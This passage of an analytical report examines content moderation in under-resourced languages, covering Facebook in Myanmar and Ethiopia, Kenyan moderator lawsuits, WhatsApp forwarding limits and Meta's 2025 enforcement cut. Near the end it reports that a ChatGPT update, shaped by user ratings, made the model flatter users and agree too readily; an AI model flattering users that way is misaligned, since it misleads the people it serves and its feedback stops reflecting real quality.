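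That figure shows that the way a company combines its reviewers' opinions can matter as much as whom it hires. It doesn't show that the discussions produced the right answers, because nobody had an independent set of correct labels, and in some cases one person persuaded the others. The number of reviewers who speak a language is also an incomplete measure in Myanmar, where Facebook counted Burmese speakers but a team of 99 could have included no Rohingya.

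Reviewers have half a minute per post, so seven people can't discuss every one. Discussion makes more sense for writing the rules, choosing the examples that reviewers learn from, and labelling a classifier's training data.

### Four languages compared

Elswah and colleagues spent 18 months studying moderation in four languages. They interviewed users, moderators and company staff, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users. In each language, companies had treated reviewers as more interchangeable than they were.

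| Language | Speakers | Who reviewed posts | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | about 100 million | North Africans who also covered the rest of the Arab world | A Tunisian might have to judge a post in a Gulf dialect |
| Kiswahili | about 80 million | Mostly Kenyans, because contractors avoided visa applications | Few reviewers knew Tanzanian usage |
| Tamil | about 80 million | People hired for their English | Some read machine translations without knowing the original language |
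| Quechua | about 10 million | A few speakers, who also reviewed Spanish | Varieties differ greatly, and spelling is not fixed |

Even fluent reviewers had little power to change rules that didn't fit. Quechua moderators worked from rules that the company had translated from English into Spanish. They left some abusive posts up because the Quechua insults had no Spanish equivalent and so broke no rule. Tamil users complained that platforms ignored harassment based on caste, which the American rules did not list as a protected characteristic.

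TikTok tried adapting its rules to each region. It allowed Kenyan videos about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but removed Tanzanian ones. This respected local norms but left users less room to challenge them, and moderators often forgot which rule applied where. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators posts from their own country, and its users seemed happier with the results. It has only three million users, so it is unclear whether a global company could do the same.

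This evidence comes mainly from interviews, and moderators who break their contracts to talk to researchers may be unhappier than most. Elswah and colleagues also did not measure how many wrong decisions these arrangements caused. But the companies' hiring and training make the complaints plausible. Applicants for Kiswahili work had to pass an English test, and interviewers asked few questions about the region. The two weeks of training that followed used examples mostly from Western countries.

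### Trauma and the Kenyan court cases

The people who best understand posts about a war often come from the places where it is happening. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) tells the story of a former university teacher it calls Wabe. He took a job in Nairobi with Sama, the outsourcing company that handled most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Within a few weeks he was seeing his friends' faces in the material he reviewed.

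Former moderators describe lasting harm. One interviewed more than 15 ex-colleagues for the Data Workers' Inquiry (2024) and found many still suffering from untreated post-traumatic stress. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) cites a survey in which 53 percent of 167 moderators reported clinical levels of distress, and a second survey by the same researchers had a similar result. Both surveys used short screening questionnaires, which can't diagnose a particular illness, and people in distress may have been more willing to respond.

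Working conditions add to the harm of watching disturbing videos. Some moderators told Elswah and colleagues that any break they took after such a video came out of their one hour of rest a day. When moderators burn out and leave, their teams lose their knowledge of dialect and slang.

In Kenya, former moderators have taken Meta and Sama to court. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that a group is seeking 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each. One of them accuses the companies of intimidating workers and dismissing those who did not comply. Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for what they call exploitative conditions.

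The central legal question is whether Meta is responsible for people it never formally employed. The dispute was still going on in November 2026, when Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, was calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Kenya's government may not support these demands. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs.

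Those jobs are insecure. In April 2026 Sama announced it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026).

### The same work for AI models

AI developers also need people who know the language. Some choose the better of two answers to the same question, which produces preference data for safety training. Others label text as harmful or harmless to train guardrails. Testers try to get unsafe answers out of a model in their own language.

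Content reviewers and data labellers are often the same workers. Elswah and colleagues found that as platforms automate, outsourcing companies increasingly give moderators data to label for filters and language models. Hellerstein's article covers people in Nairobi who moderated content for ChatGPT as well as for Meta and TikTok. The reluctance to pay for moderation also seems to extend to labelling. Experts told Shahid and colleagues that companies had always underfunded labelling in the languages of "less profitable regions".

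A labeller's mistakes spread further than a moderator's. When a moderator misreads "Woyane", the error affects one post. If the people who write preference data misread it in the same way, the model may repeat the error in every conversation about Tigray. But labellers don't have a live queue, so a developer can give them ten minutes for a difficult example and let them discuss it, as the DAIR researchers did, which no platform could do with millions of posts.

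### What native-authored data costs

Mustafa and Wu report what several teams needed to produce safety tests with native speakers. RTP-LX, a test of toxic text in 28 languages, paid professionals 19 to 54 dollars an hour to adapt the material to each culture. Assuming a 160-hour month, that is three to ten times what Facebook's reviewers in Kuala Lumpur earned. AfriHate, the collection of African tweets, required more than 20 institutions and a grant from the Lacuna Fund to produce about 75,000 labelled items in 15 languages.

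Smaller projects give an idea of what it takes to cover one language. Thirty Bengali speakers wrote the 3,000 items in BengaliMoralBench, which cover situations such as good manners during a power cut. For AraSafe, 110 Arabic speakers from eight countries contributed 12,000 prompts, but about two-thirds of them came from Egypt, so paying native speakers does not by itself produce a fair mix of dialects.

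None of this is expensive for a large developer. Suppose someone takes ten minutes to write a test question, and two other speakers each spend five minutes checking it. A set of 3,000 questions would take 1,000 hours, or $19,000 to $54,000 at RTP-LX's rates. Finding the speakers, agreeing on the rules and managing the work would add to the cost, and may be the harder part, judging by the 20 institutions involved in AfriHate.

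People already do this work for other purposes. Nine of the ten tests of general ability that Mustafa and Wu reviewed focused on under-resourced languages, compared with only seven of the 27 safety tests.

### Whether AI can replace the labellers

Developers have an incentive to let a model do the labelling. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023) gave them early encouragement. But its tasks included sorting tweets about content moderation and tweets by members of the US Congress, and a model that does this well may still fail to recognise an insult in Oromo.

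*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight major languages, with three people judging each tweet. The researchers then ran existing classifiers and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on the tweets. GPT-5.1 caught most of the hate speech only by also flagging a lot of harmless text. The models did worst in the non-European languages, such as Arabic, even though these have far more digital text than Amharic or Oromo.

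Newer models would probably do better, and the researchers gave GPT-5.1 no labelled examples to learn from. Some of its apparent errors may also be reasonable disagreements, since the human labellers agreed with one another only moderately.

The AfriHate comparison is still the best available measure of the loss for under-resourced languages. In it, GPT-4o's F1 was lower than the trained classifier's by .10 in Amharic and .32 in Hausa, but was not lower in Yoruba.

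Combining people with models looks more promising. When English material was translated into Bengali for LinguaSafe, another multilingual safety test, 71 percent of the translations contained errors. Having a language model rewrite the text and people correct it cut the error rate to 12 percent, according to Mustafa and Wu. Like Facebook's figures for Myanmar, these don't show how much of the improvement was due to the people.

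Software can also help people choose what to read. In Tonneau and colleagues' data, only about one tweet in 345 was hateful, but about half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2 percent of tweets that the classifiers scored highest. A reviewer who read only that part would find hate speech in about one tweet in 22. In the researchers' simulation, about 1,000 reviewers could prevent most exposure to hate speech in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many, partly because the classifiers ranked Arabic tweets less well. AI therefore saves less human work in languages where reviewers are harder to find.

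A developer that uses AI labels in Oromo still needs a few Oromo speakers to check them. If the labels are wrong about 10 percent of the time, a random sample of 400 is enough to estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points. At two minutes a label, one person could check the sample in less than two working days. Hateful text is rare, so the developer would need one sample of text the model flagged and another of text it passed.

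## User reports, appeals and warnings from local groups

Facebook's Burmese reviewers mainly checked posts that users had reported. The company therefore relied on people in Myanmar to find hate speech, but for years it gave them poor tools for doing so.

### Early warnings in Myanmar

When Facebook took off in Myanmar around 2013, people could post in Burmese, but the menus, including those for reporting a post, were in English. Reuters noted that most people there don't speak English. Volunteers later helped translate the interface, though the reporting menus apparently stayed in English until spring 2018. In July 2014 Mia Garlick, a Facebook policy director, told an audience in Yangon that the company would speed up the Burmese translation of its rules, the Community Standards. Facebook published the translation 14 months later, according to WIRED's *How Facebook’s Rise Fueled Chaos and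 Confusion in Myanmar*.

Font problems were only part of the reason people rarely reported posts in Burmese. In an August 2018 statement quoted by Global Voices, Facebook also blamed its reporting tools and "a lack of familiarity with our policies". When people in a country can't report hate speech, staff in California can easily mistake the lack of reports for a lack of hate speech.

Reports that did get through could fail on a technicality. One post showed a photograph of an aid worker in Rakhine State and called him "a traitor to the nation". Users had shared it 229 times when an activist reported it as harassment. Facebook replied that the photograph didn't break its rules. Activists complained for six weeks before an employee explained that the activist had reported the photograph and not the comment above it. Facebook eventually took the post down.

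These activists had far better access than ordinary users, because they belonged to a private Facebook group that included company staff. Others took their warnings to headquarters. In November 2013 Aela Callan, a documentary filmmaker, met Elliott Schrage, a Facebook vice president, to describe the hate speech she had found. He referred her to a company project for bringing the internet to developing countries and to two other officials, but she said none of them could deal with the problem. Schissler sent the company examples throughout 2014 and spoke at its headquarters in March 2015. David Madden, founder of the Yangon technology hub Phandeeyar, gave a similar talk two months later. He and his colleagues contacted Facebook "many dozens" of times over the following years.

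Facebook removed individual pages that these activists reported, including one whose title promised to "genocide" all Muslims. But they had been asking it to fix its system for finding such pages. Garlick later admitted that the company had been "too slow to respond" to them.

Myanmar's government also had trouble reaching Facebook. In July 2014, after a false rumour of rape set off deadly riots in Mandalay, the government briefly blocked the site and asked a consultant, Chris Tun, to contact the company. Facebook agreed to take reports of false news by email, but Tun found that officials had to translate the Burmese posts into English first. Facebook had one Burmese-speaking reviewer at the time, so a better reporting form would not have solved the problem.

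### The letter to Zuckerberg

In September 2017, messages spread across Myanmar on Facebook Messenger, some warning Buddhists of an imminent Muslim attack and others warning Muslims of a Buddhist one. Phandeeyar and five other local groups reported the messages to Facebook. The following spring, Mark Zuckerberg told the news site Vox that Facebook's systems had detected them. The six groups disputed this in an open letter, saying they believed the "system" in this case was their own reporting.

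Facebook took three days to act even with help from local groups, according to BusinessLIVE's *Myanmar activists get Mark Zuckerberg’s attention in fight against Facebook hate speech* (2018). Myanmar civil society organizations (2018) complained that the company relied too much on outsiders and had no proper way to escalate an emergency. They also wanted it to work with them on lasting solutions and to be more open about what it was doing. Zuckerberg apologised.

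Well-connected people could get posts removed. When Reuters sent Facebook some of the posts it had collected, the company removed them and said all of them broke its rules. Facebook had also removed threats against Reuters journalists several times at the agency's request. It therefore had rules against these posts and staff who could apply them, but an ordinary user's report often didn't lead to the same decision. Jes Kaliebe Petersen, Phandeeyar's chief executive, objected that reporting shouldn't depend on organisations like his, or on people who happened to know someone at Facebook.

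### The killing of Meareg Amare

Facebook had similar gaps in Ethiopia. It first translated its Community Standards into Amharic in 2020, after the murder of Hachalu Hundessa. According to Amnesty International, the company acknowledged in internal documents from that year that language barriers stopped Ethiopians from reporting posts. In June 2020, employees reviewed the information the company received from users and partners and found "significant gaps" in the countries most at risk, including Myanmar and Ethiopia.

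Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan, taught chemistry at Bahir Dar University, in the Amhara region. On 9 October 2021 an anonymous Facebook page called "BDU Staff", which had more than 50,000 followers, posted his photograph and accused him of "abuses". The next day it named his neighbourhood and alleged that he had helped massacre people. Commenters called him a snake, and some asked why the page was warning him instead of sending people to his house.

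His son, Abrham Meareg, repeatedly reported the posts through Facebook's ordinary tools, starting on 14 October. On 3 November a group of men followed the professor home from the university and shot him outside his house, then threatened onlookers who tried to help him. Facebook first replied to Abrham on 11 November, four weeks after his first report and eight days after the killing. According to Abrham, one of the posts was still circulating in December 2022.

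Abrham believes his father would be alive if Facebook had taken the posts down. Neighbours told him that the killers repeatedly referred to the Facebook post as people tried to give first aid. This is second-hand testimony, but it connects particular posts to a particular killing much more closely than anything known about the army's pages in Myanmar. The posts had already been up for four or five days when Abrham first reported them, so even if Facebook had removed them that day, local readers would have known the professor's name and neighbourhood. Removing them then would have limited how many more people learned these details over the next 20 days, but nobody can say whether that would have saved his life.

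Some dangerous posts go unreported because their targets don't take them seriously. In December 2020 several Facebook pages accused Itsay Assefa, a Tigrayan businessman living in Oromia, of supporting the Oromo Liberation Army. He knew about the posts and had received a threat by text message, but his daughter told Amnesty that he "underestimated" them. His family learned of the posts only after militiamen had killed him and one of his sons in late 2022.

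### The Kenyan lawsuit

Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group, sued Meta in Kenya's High Court on 14 December 2022. Tekle had researched abuses in Ethiopia for Amnesty and had become a target of Facebook posts himself. When he reported such posts, he either got no answer or heard much later that they broke no rules.

The petitioners want the court to order Meta to stop promoting violent content and to hire enough moderators who know the relevant languages. They also want two funds for victims, worth £1.8 billion in total, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025).

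The courts have so far mainly considered whether Kenya can hear the case. Meta argued that it is not registered there and that Facebook's terms of service send such disputes to an American court. In April 2025 the High Court rejected this argument because the contractor Sama was reviewing Facebook posts in Nairobi when the petitioners filed. It also decided that the case raised issues serious enough for a panel of judges. Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025) reports that Meta's lawyers asked for permission to appeal.

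*Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias, 2026) describes the ruling as clearing the way for a trial. But according to Gathimba, on 12 November 2026 the court was still due to hear a preliminary dispute over whether the petitioners could add new evidence. Almost four years after the filing, the Tigray truce had collapsed and no court had ruled on whether Meta bears any responsibility for the professor's death.

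### Testing reports and appeals in 2026

The complaints from Myanmar and Ethiopia describe individual failures, which could be exceptions among many reports that worked. Human Rights Myanmar ran a more systematic test between August 2025 and July 2026. The group searched for Facebook posts severe enough that international human rights law would allow or require restricting them, and found 232. More than half targeted the Rohingya.

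The group watched each post for a month without intervening, then reported those still online under Facebook's category for hateful speech. Its staff filed the reports from inside Myanmar, using ordinary accounts with no visible link to the organisation so that Facebook would treat them like any other users. They appealed every rejected report.

| Stage | Posts that came down | Posts still online |
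|---|---|---|
| First month, before any report by the group | 132 | 100 |
| After 100 reports | 3 | 97 |
| After 89 appeals | about 13 | 84 |

Facebook rejected 89 of the 100 reports and never answered the other eight that it didn't accept. Appeals did better, with about 15 percent succeeding, but 9 percent of them also went unanswered. Altogether the group made 189 submissions to bring down about 16 posts, or roughly 12 for each post. Few ordinary users would be so persistent. (A chart in the report gives 140 deletions after the reporting stage. The correct figure seems to be 135, since 132 and 3 make 135 and the same chart shows 97 posts remaining.)

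Delays would also have limited the value of the decisions. The median wait was four days for a report and six and a half for an appeal. Most people who see a post see it soon after publication, so if a user reported a post on its first day and won on appeal, the post would typically have come down after most of its readers had already seen it.

Facebook rejected most reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after submission, and most appeals after exactly 156 hours. Successful reports and appeals showed no such pattern. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that Facebook may automatically reject reports that nobody has assessed by a deadline, perhaps to keep its queue short. The group stresses that batch processing or some other routine could also explain the timing.

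The group's own figures make the pattern look even stronger than its report suggests. Facebook decided 32 reports within two days and 92 within a month, so 60 decisions took between two days and a month. The same calculation for appeals gives about 53, for a total of roughly 113. The group saw the exact intervals in more than 100 submissions, which is nearly all of these slower decisions. Reviewers working through a queue would not finish at such regular times, although Facebook could have released their decisions on a schedule. The company could settle the question by publishing how many reports it closes without an assessment.

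The test's 3 percent success rate is limited evidence about reporting in general, because every reported post had already survived for a month and Facebook may have reviewed and cleared some of them before. Other users' reports may also have helped bring down some of the first 132 posts. DVB's *Meta’s moderation shift leaves Myanmar nationalities exposed to online hate* (2026) attributes all of those removals to Facebook's automated moderation, but Facebook's notices don't show who removed a post. A fairer test would be to report a random half of new posts on the first day and compare the two halves after a month.

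Human Rights Myanmar found the posts through keyword searches, Facebook's recommendations and referrals from other organisations, so the sample doesn't represent all hate speech in Myanmar. It also left out the most dangerous posts, which the group reported immediately instead of watching for a month, so the test doesn't show how Facebook handles an urgent call for violence. The group judged posts by international law, while Facebook's reviewers apply the company's own rules, which Meta had begun enforcing less actively in January 2025. The group expected posts this severe to break those rules as well, but reviewers may have disagreed about some.

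The group could not run such a test on Telegram. It found 301 hateful posts there, but Telegram didn't reveal whether anyone had looked at the group's reports, and it offered no appeal comparable to Facebook's.

### Unpaid volunteers and rival groups

In Ethiopia, volunteers report posts and help other users do the same. For the study that also tested classifiers on Ethiopian posts, Chala interviewed 20 people who check facts or answer hate speech online, most of them unpaid. One of them, whom Chala calls Senait, translates platforms' rules into Amharic and Oromo and shows users how to report a post. Others check videos, translate, and ask people who know a dialect what a phrase means before they decide whether to report it.

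The platforms don't pay for this work or provide the counselling that some employed moderators receive. Senait said it took "time, sleep, attention, and sometimes peace of mind." Another fact-checker described living on other jobs, grants and small amounts of institutional support. When a grant ends or a volunteer burns out, the platform may lose its best source of reports in a language without anyone at the company noticing.

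People can also use reporting tools to try to silence their opponents. Several of Chala's interviewees described posts that were doing well and then attracted a burst of reports. "People use platform rules as weapons in political conflict," said one, who works for a local civil society organisation. Chala recruited people from opposing political camps, so the complaint comes from more than one side. But the interviews don't show how often mass reporting happens or how often it succeeds. The interviewees believed that platforms treat hostile and honest reports alike, though they couldn't check this from outside.

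If a platform gives priority to the posts with the most reports, fifty organised partisans will get a faster response than one frightened son in Bahir Dar. It could instead give more weight to users whose earlier reports proved correct, but this would work only if reviewers had judged those reports well. If reviewers had misread the language, the system would give less weight to users who understand it better than the reviewers do.

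People whose posts are wrongly removed depend on appeals, but Chala's interviewees had little faith in them. One, who runs a fact-checking page on TikTok, said appeals usually get a generic answer, if any.

### Trusted Partners

Meta's Trusted Partner programme gives selected local organisations their own channel for reporting harmful content. This should avoid the main problems with public reporting, since the partners know the language and are less likely than anonymous users to report in bad faith. David Kaye, then the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression, called for rapid channels like this in Ethiopia nearly a year before the Tigray war.

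Partners there were disappointed with the channel. Gelila, who worked for a partner organisation during the war, told Amnesty International that Meta was "extremely slow" and that its staff applied standards far removed from what people on the ground understood as hate speech. Gathimba cites another partner who urged Facebook to take down dangerous posts and was told that its staff were not "arbiters of truth". That answer would be reasonable in a dispute about facts, but it is a poor response to a warning that a post could get someone killed.

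This evidence consists of a few partners' recollections, and people with a complaint are more likely to speak to researchers. It doesn't show how many reports the partners sent or how many succeeded. Yet Facebook's own moderators described similar delays. Taye, who reviewed Ethiopian posts for Sama, told Amnesty that his team reported new terms for inciting violence against Tigrayans to quality analysts, who passed them on to specialists in Ireland. An answer could take months. If people working on Facebook's moderation had to wait that long, a faster way of submitting reports would not have helped outside groups much unless someone who understood the reports also had the authority to act on them quickly.

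### Who can report an unsafe AI answer

The Messenger warnings of September 2017 were private, but they spread so widely that local groups heard of them. An AI assistant's answer usually reaches only the user. A mother in Sylhet who asks in Bengali how much paracetamol to give her child can't report a wrong dose if she believes it. She would have no sign of danger, whereas Itsay Assefa knew what people had written about him, although he misjudged the danger.

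Users will probably complain when a model declines their harmless questions, but those who wanted harmful help won't complain about getting it. Complaints therefore give a developer much better information about over-refusal than about unsafe answers. A developer that relied on them would tend to make its model more permissive, including in languages where it was already too permissive.

User feedback can also mislead AI companies. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have buttons for rating an answer as good or bad. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later said that a training signal based on these ratings had probably contributed. Users had given good ratings to answers they liked, including some that were not good for them.

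People can use a thumbs-down button without reading English, which makes it better than Facebook's English menus. But the button doesn't show what was wrong, and a written explanation in Oromo helps only if someone at the company can read Oromo or has a reliable translation. There is little public information about which languages the people reviewing this feedback know.

Developers also receive few reports in small languages. Suppose people have 10,000 conversations a day with an assistant in Oromo, one in 1,000 includes a harmful answer, and users report 2 percent of those. The developer would receive one useful report every five days, mixed in with complaints about slow replies and bad grammar. If it received none for a month, it would learn very little about whether the model was safe.

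Other channels mostly serve specialists. Anthropic, for example, has paid outside researchers to find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Such programmes reward people who attack a model deliberately and are not designed for someone who asks an ordinary question and gets a dangerous answer. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, accepts submissions from outsiders and includes Reuters' investigation of Facebook in Myanmar. But someone has to recognise the harm, connect it to an AI system and describe it before it can appear there.

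User reports may also go to the wrong company. Someone who uses a Burmese chatbot built on an open-weight model can complain to the business that runs it, but that business may be unable to fix the model and has no obvious reason to tell the model's developer. Even if the developer finds out, it cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded.

A good report about an AI model can nevertheless achieve more than a report about a post. Removing a post about Meareg Amare would have left copies elsewhere. If a user reports that an assistant recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine in Bengali, the developer can ask the model the same question, try different wordings and other medicines, and correct the model for everyone who speaks the language. The developer needs far fewer reports than Facebook did, provided they come from people who can recognise a mistake.

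Those people will often be professionals who see what happens after the conversation. A nurse may treat several patients who followed the same bad advice from an assistant, and a legal aid worker may meet clients who missed a deadline because an assistant gave them the wrong date. These professionals are the closest equivalent to the groups that reported the Messenger warnings in Myanmar. Developers could pay some of them in each country to report what they see, and give them a named contact who knows the language and has to reply within a day or two.

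## Limits on sharing, account bans and crisis teams

When users report a post, someone who reads the language has to judge it. Companies can also limit the sharing of all messages, remove accounts because of who runs them, or put a country under emergency watch. These measures require much less reading, so they should suit languages with few reviewers and weak classifiers. WhatsApp depends on them because it encrypts messages and cannot read them in any language.

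### Forwarding limits after the Indian lynchings

Over two months in the summer of 2018, mobs in India killed more than 20 people after rumours on WhatsApp accused them of child kidnapping and other crimes, according to Dawn. The government threatened to take WhatsApp to court. That week, in *More changes to forwarding* (2018), the company announced a test that would let Indian users forward a message to only five chats at once. It also removed the quick forward button beside photos and videos. Users elsewhere could forward to 20 chats, Fortune (2018) reported.

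WhatsApp tightened the limits over the next four years. It gave most of the figures below to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had petitioned WhatsApp to do more during elections.

| Date | Limit | Fall reported by WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Five chats at once in India, 20 elsewhere | No separate figure |
| January 2019 | Five chats at once worldwide | Over 25% of all forwarded messages |
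| April 2020 | One chat at once for messages already forwarded at least five times | Over 70% of these messages |
| May 2022 | One group at once for messages already forwarded even once | No figure |

If everyone who received a message forwarded it to 20 chats, it would reach 8,000 new chats in the third round, compared with 125 under a limit of five. Total forwarding fell much less than this suggests, probably because most people had never forwarded anything to more than five chats at once. Anyone determined to spread a message can also forward it repeatedly, or paste it into a new message, which starts a new count.

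The 70 percent fall is also less impressive than it looks. WhatsApp reported it about two weeks after introducing the limit, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020). WhatsApp had introduced the limit because forwarding rose sharply at the start of the pandemic, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. These heavily forwarded messages also made up only about 1 percent of the content that Indian and Brazilian users donated to researchers through *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), a data collection tool.

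Outside researchers have had to estimate the limits' effect by simulation. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), Melo, Vieira and colleagues mapped public political groups in India, Brazil and Indonesia and modelled a rumour spreading through them like an infection. Lowering the limit from 256 chats to five slowed the rumour by a factor of ten to a hundred. Slowing a rumour can stop it if people lose interest before it spreads widely, and 80 percent of the images in the data circulated for no more than two days. But a contagious enough rumour still reached almost everyone. In a simulation using the timing of real posts in India, 60 percent of users saw the rumour within 200 minutes, even with the five-chat limit.

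The simulation covered only public groups, while most WhatsApp conversations are private. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) studied mostly private groups. About 3,500 people in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, donated messages from 5,953 groups between October 2023 and June 2024, when all the limits were in force. A professional fact-checker labelled the messages from the first three months that had been forwarded at least five times. Of those with a clear label, 628 were misinformation, hate speech or propaganda and 1,149 were harmless.

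From a small sample of groups, the researchers estimated that a hateful message reached an average of roughly 900 groups and a harmless viral one roughly 530. These totals are rough, because the method overestimated the depth of short-lived chains by about a fifth when the researchers tested it on artificial data. The finding that hateful messages spread further than harmless ones, even with the limits in place, is more reliable. But the study has no data from before 2018, so it can't show how far hateful messages would have spread without the limits.

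Sharing limits don't stop messages from spreading, partly because groups are large. The median group in the study had 104 members. If only three members of each group forward a message to one new group each, the number of groups receiving it still triples in every round.

The limits work for video, which made up 87 percent of the viral hate messages. A text classifier would have missed these, even in Hindi. But the limits also slow harmless messages such as greetings, prayers and local news, nearly two for each harmful one in this sample. WhatsApp acknowledges this tradeoff and says it accepted it to keep users safe.

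For the same reason, the company refused Mozilla's request to tighten the limits during elections. It added that limits in one country would miss voters abroad and that more than 60 countries were voting that year. Mozilla acknowledged these difficulties but thought WhatsApp could overcome them. WhatsApp had shown it could adjust the limits for one country in 2018, when it gave India a lower limit than the rest of the world for six months.

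These figures all measure sharing rather than attacks. Even if lynchings fell after July 2018, it would be hard to attribute the drop to the limit, because the killings had also drawn government and press attention. A rumour about a stranger in one village can also lead to a killing after reaching five chats or fewer.

### Lowering the rank of reshared posts

On a public feed, a company can count how often people have reshared a post and rank it lower as the number grows, without anyone having to read the post. It stays up, but fewer people see it.

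*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes an experiment during the 2020 American election in which researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of randomly chosen, consenting Facebook users for three months. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about the news, but their beliefs and opinions did not detectably change. Lowering the rank of reshared posts is milder than removing them, so it would probably have smaller effects.

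If warnings and corrections spread slowly, people would lose more in a country where Facebook is the main source of news than in the United States, where people have many others. A limit on reshares would also do little against a page that already has a large audience, like the one that named Meareg Amare. His killers could have learned of its posts by following the page or knowing someone who did.

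Around the November 2020 election in Myanmar, Facebook also began reducing the spread of individual posts that its software rated as likely to break its rules on hate speech and incitement. Unlike a reshare limit, this requires a classifier that works in Burmese. It's unclear how well such measures work there now. Human Rights Myanmar set up new accounts and searched for material about ethnic, religious and other protected groups. Facebook soon began recommending discriminatory posts, though the group considers this too little evidence to judge the recommendation system as a whole.

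### Banning Myanmar's army

Facebook banned 20 individuals and organisations linked to Myanmar's army in 2018, including its commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. It still let the army keep official pages. Between 2018 and 2020, the company also removed at least six networks of accounts that the army had used while hiding its identity.

On 1 February 2021 the army seized power. Facebook (2021) describes in a series of updates how it responded:

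- By 11 February it had sharply reduced the distribution of military pages that kept spreading misinformation, and stopped recommending them. It also suspended government agencies' usual channel for requesting removals.
- On 24 February it banned the army's remaining accounts and the media it controlled, and stopped army-linked businesses from advertising.
- In December, by then called Meta, it removed the pages of these businesses as well.

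A ban spares reviewers from judging each post, but someone has to find out who runs each account. To identify the army's businesses for its ban, Facebook relied on a 2019 report by the United Nations fact-finding mission.

Most of the evidence on effectiveness is a record of what Facebook removed. The company did not publish how much hate speech or army propaganda people in Myanmar saw before and after the ban. It did report that the army tried to rebuild networks it had lost, which suggests that the bans inconvenienced the army without ending its activity. Meta (2026) has since written about its enforcement in general that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them".

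Some hateful content may have moved to other platforms. Human Rights Myanmar found explicit incitement to physical harm in 13 percent of the hateful posts it collected on Telegram and TikTok, but in only 1 percent of those on Facebook. The difference would fit such a move, but the group did not design its sample to compare platforms.

The bans also deprived ordinary users of some information, since even people who distrust an army may need to know what it has announced. Facebook exempted ministries that provided essential public services, including health and education. The exemption was sensible during a pandemic, although the junta now controlled those ministries too.

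### The crisis team after the coup

After the coup, Facebook ran a round-the-clock operations centre for Myanmar, staffed by specialists from across the company and Myanmar nationals who spoke local languages. Such a team still needs people who can read posts, but fewer of them, because it can change the rules for a whole country instead of deciding every case. In Myanmar, Facebook removed calls to bring weapons to any location and false claims of widespread election fraud, which the army had used to justify the coup.

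Facebook also introduced a feature that let people lock their profiles, after discussing security with activists and journalists. Strangers could not see a locked profile's posts or download its full-size profile picture. This protects users equally well in Burmese, Shan or Rohingya, and inconveniences other people very little. But Facebook didn't launch it until 31 March, two months after the coup.

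Some of the emergency rules restricted people who opposed the army. From April, Facebook removed posts that praised violence by the security forces or by protesters, including protesters' attacks on soldiers. The company had reasons to apply one rule to both sides, but protesters probably felt the restriction more, because the army was firing on crowds.

Nobody has measured what the crisis team achieved. In its announcement, Facebook said it had acted on 350,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2020, 99 percent of them before any user reported them, but this was before the coup. A fair test would compare similar emergencies with and without such a team, but Facebook assigned teams partly by how it ranked countries for risk, so countries with teams were not comparable to those without.

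### Meta's change of policy in January 2025

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had reached a point of "too many mistakes and too much censorship". According to Tech Policy Press, Meta would use automated filters only against illegal and high-severity violations, and wait for a user report before acting on the rest. It would also raise the confidence threshold at which its systems remove a post. Meta also lifted some restrictions on speech about immigration and gender.

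Human Rights Myanmar compiled Meta's worldwide figures for Facebook before and after the change. The last two columns are calculated from Meta's proactive rates.

| Category | Period | Removals (millions) | Found by Facebook | Reported by users first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and incitement | Second half of 2024 | 11.5 | 11.27 | 0.23 |
| Violence and incitement | Second half of 2025 | 1.4 | 0.99–1.13 | 0.27–0.41 |
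| Hateful conduct | Second half of 2024 | 12.2 | 11.59 | 0.61 |
| Hateful conduct | Second half of 2025 | 2.5 | 1.65–1.85 | 0.65–0.85 |

Facebook's removals for violence and incitement fell by 88 percent, and its removals for hateful conduct fell by 80 percent. Nearly all of the decline was in removals that began with automated detection. Removals that began with a user report rose slightly, but the increase offset less than 3 percent of that drop.

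Meta had a serious reason for the change. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten may have broken no rule. Arabic speakers had already complained for years about losing harmless posts to counterterrorism filters. Meta said it halved its mistakes in the United States within a few months. By mid-2026, about 91 percent of its removals on Facebook worldwide were correct, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

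However, correcting mistakes can explain only a small part of the fall if those error rates also applied to violence and incitement. If a fifth of the 11.5 million removals had been mistakes, Meta could have avoided all of them and still removed 9.2 million posts, but it removed only 1.4 million. Meta's classifiers may have made more errors in this category, perhaps by misreading jokes and song lyrics as threats, but mistakes could explain the whole decline only if nearly nine in ten removals had been wrong.

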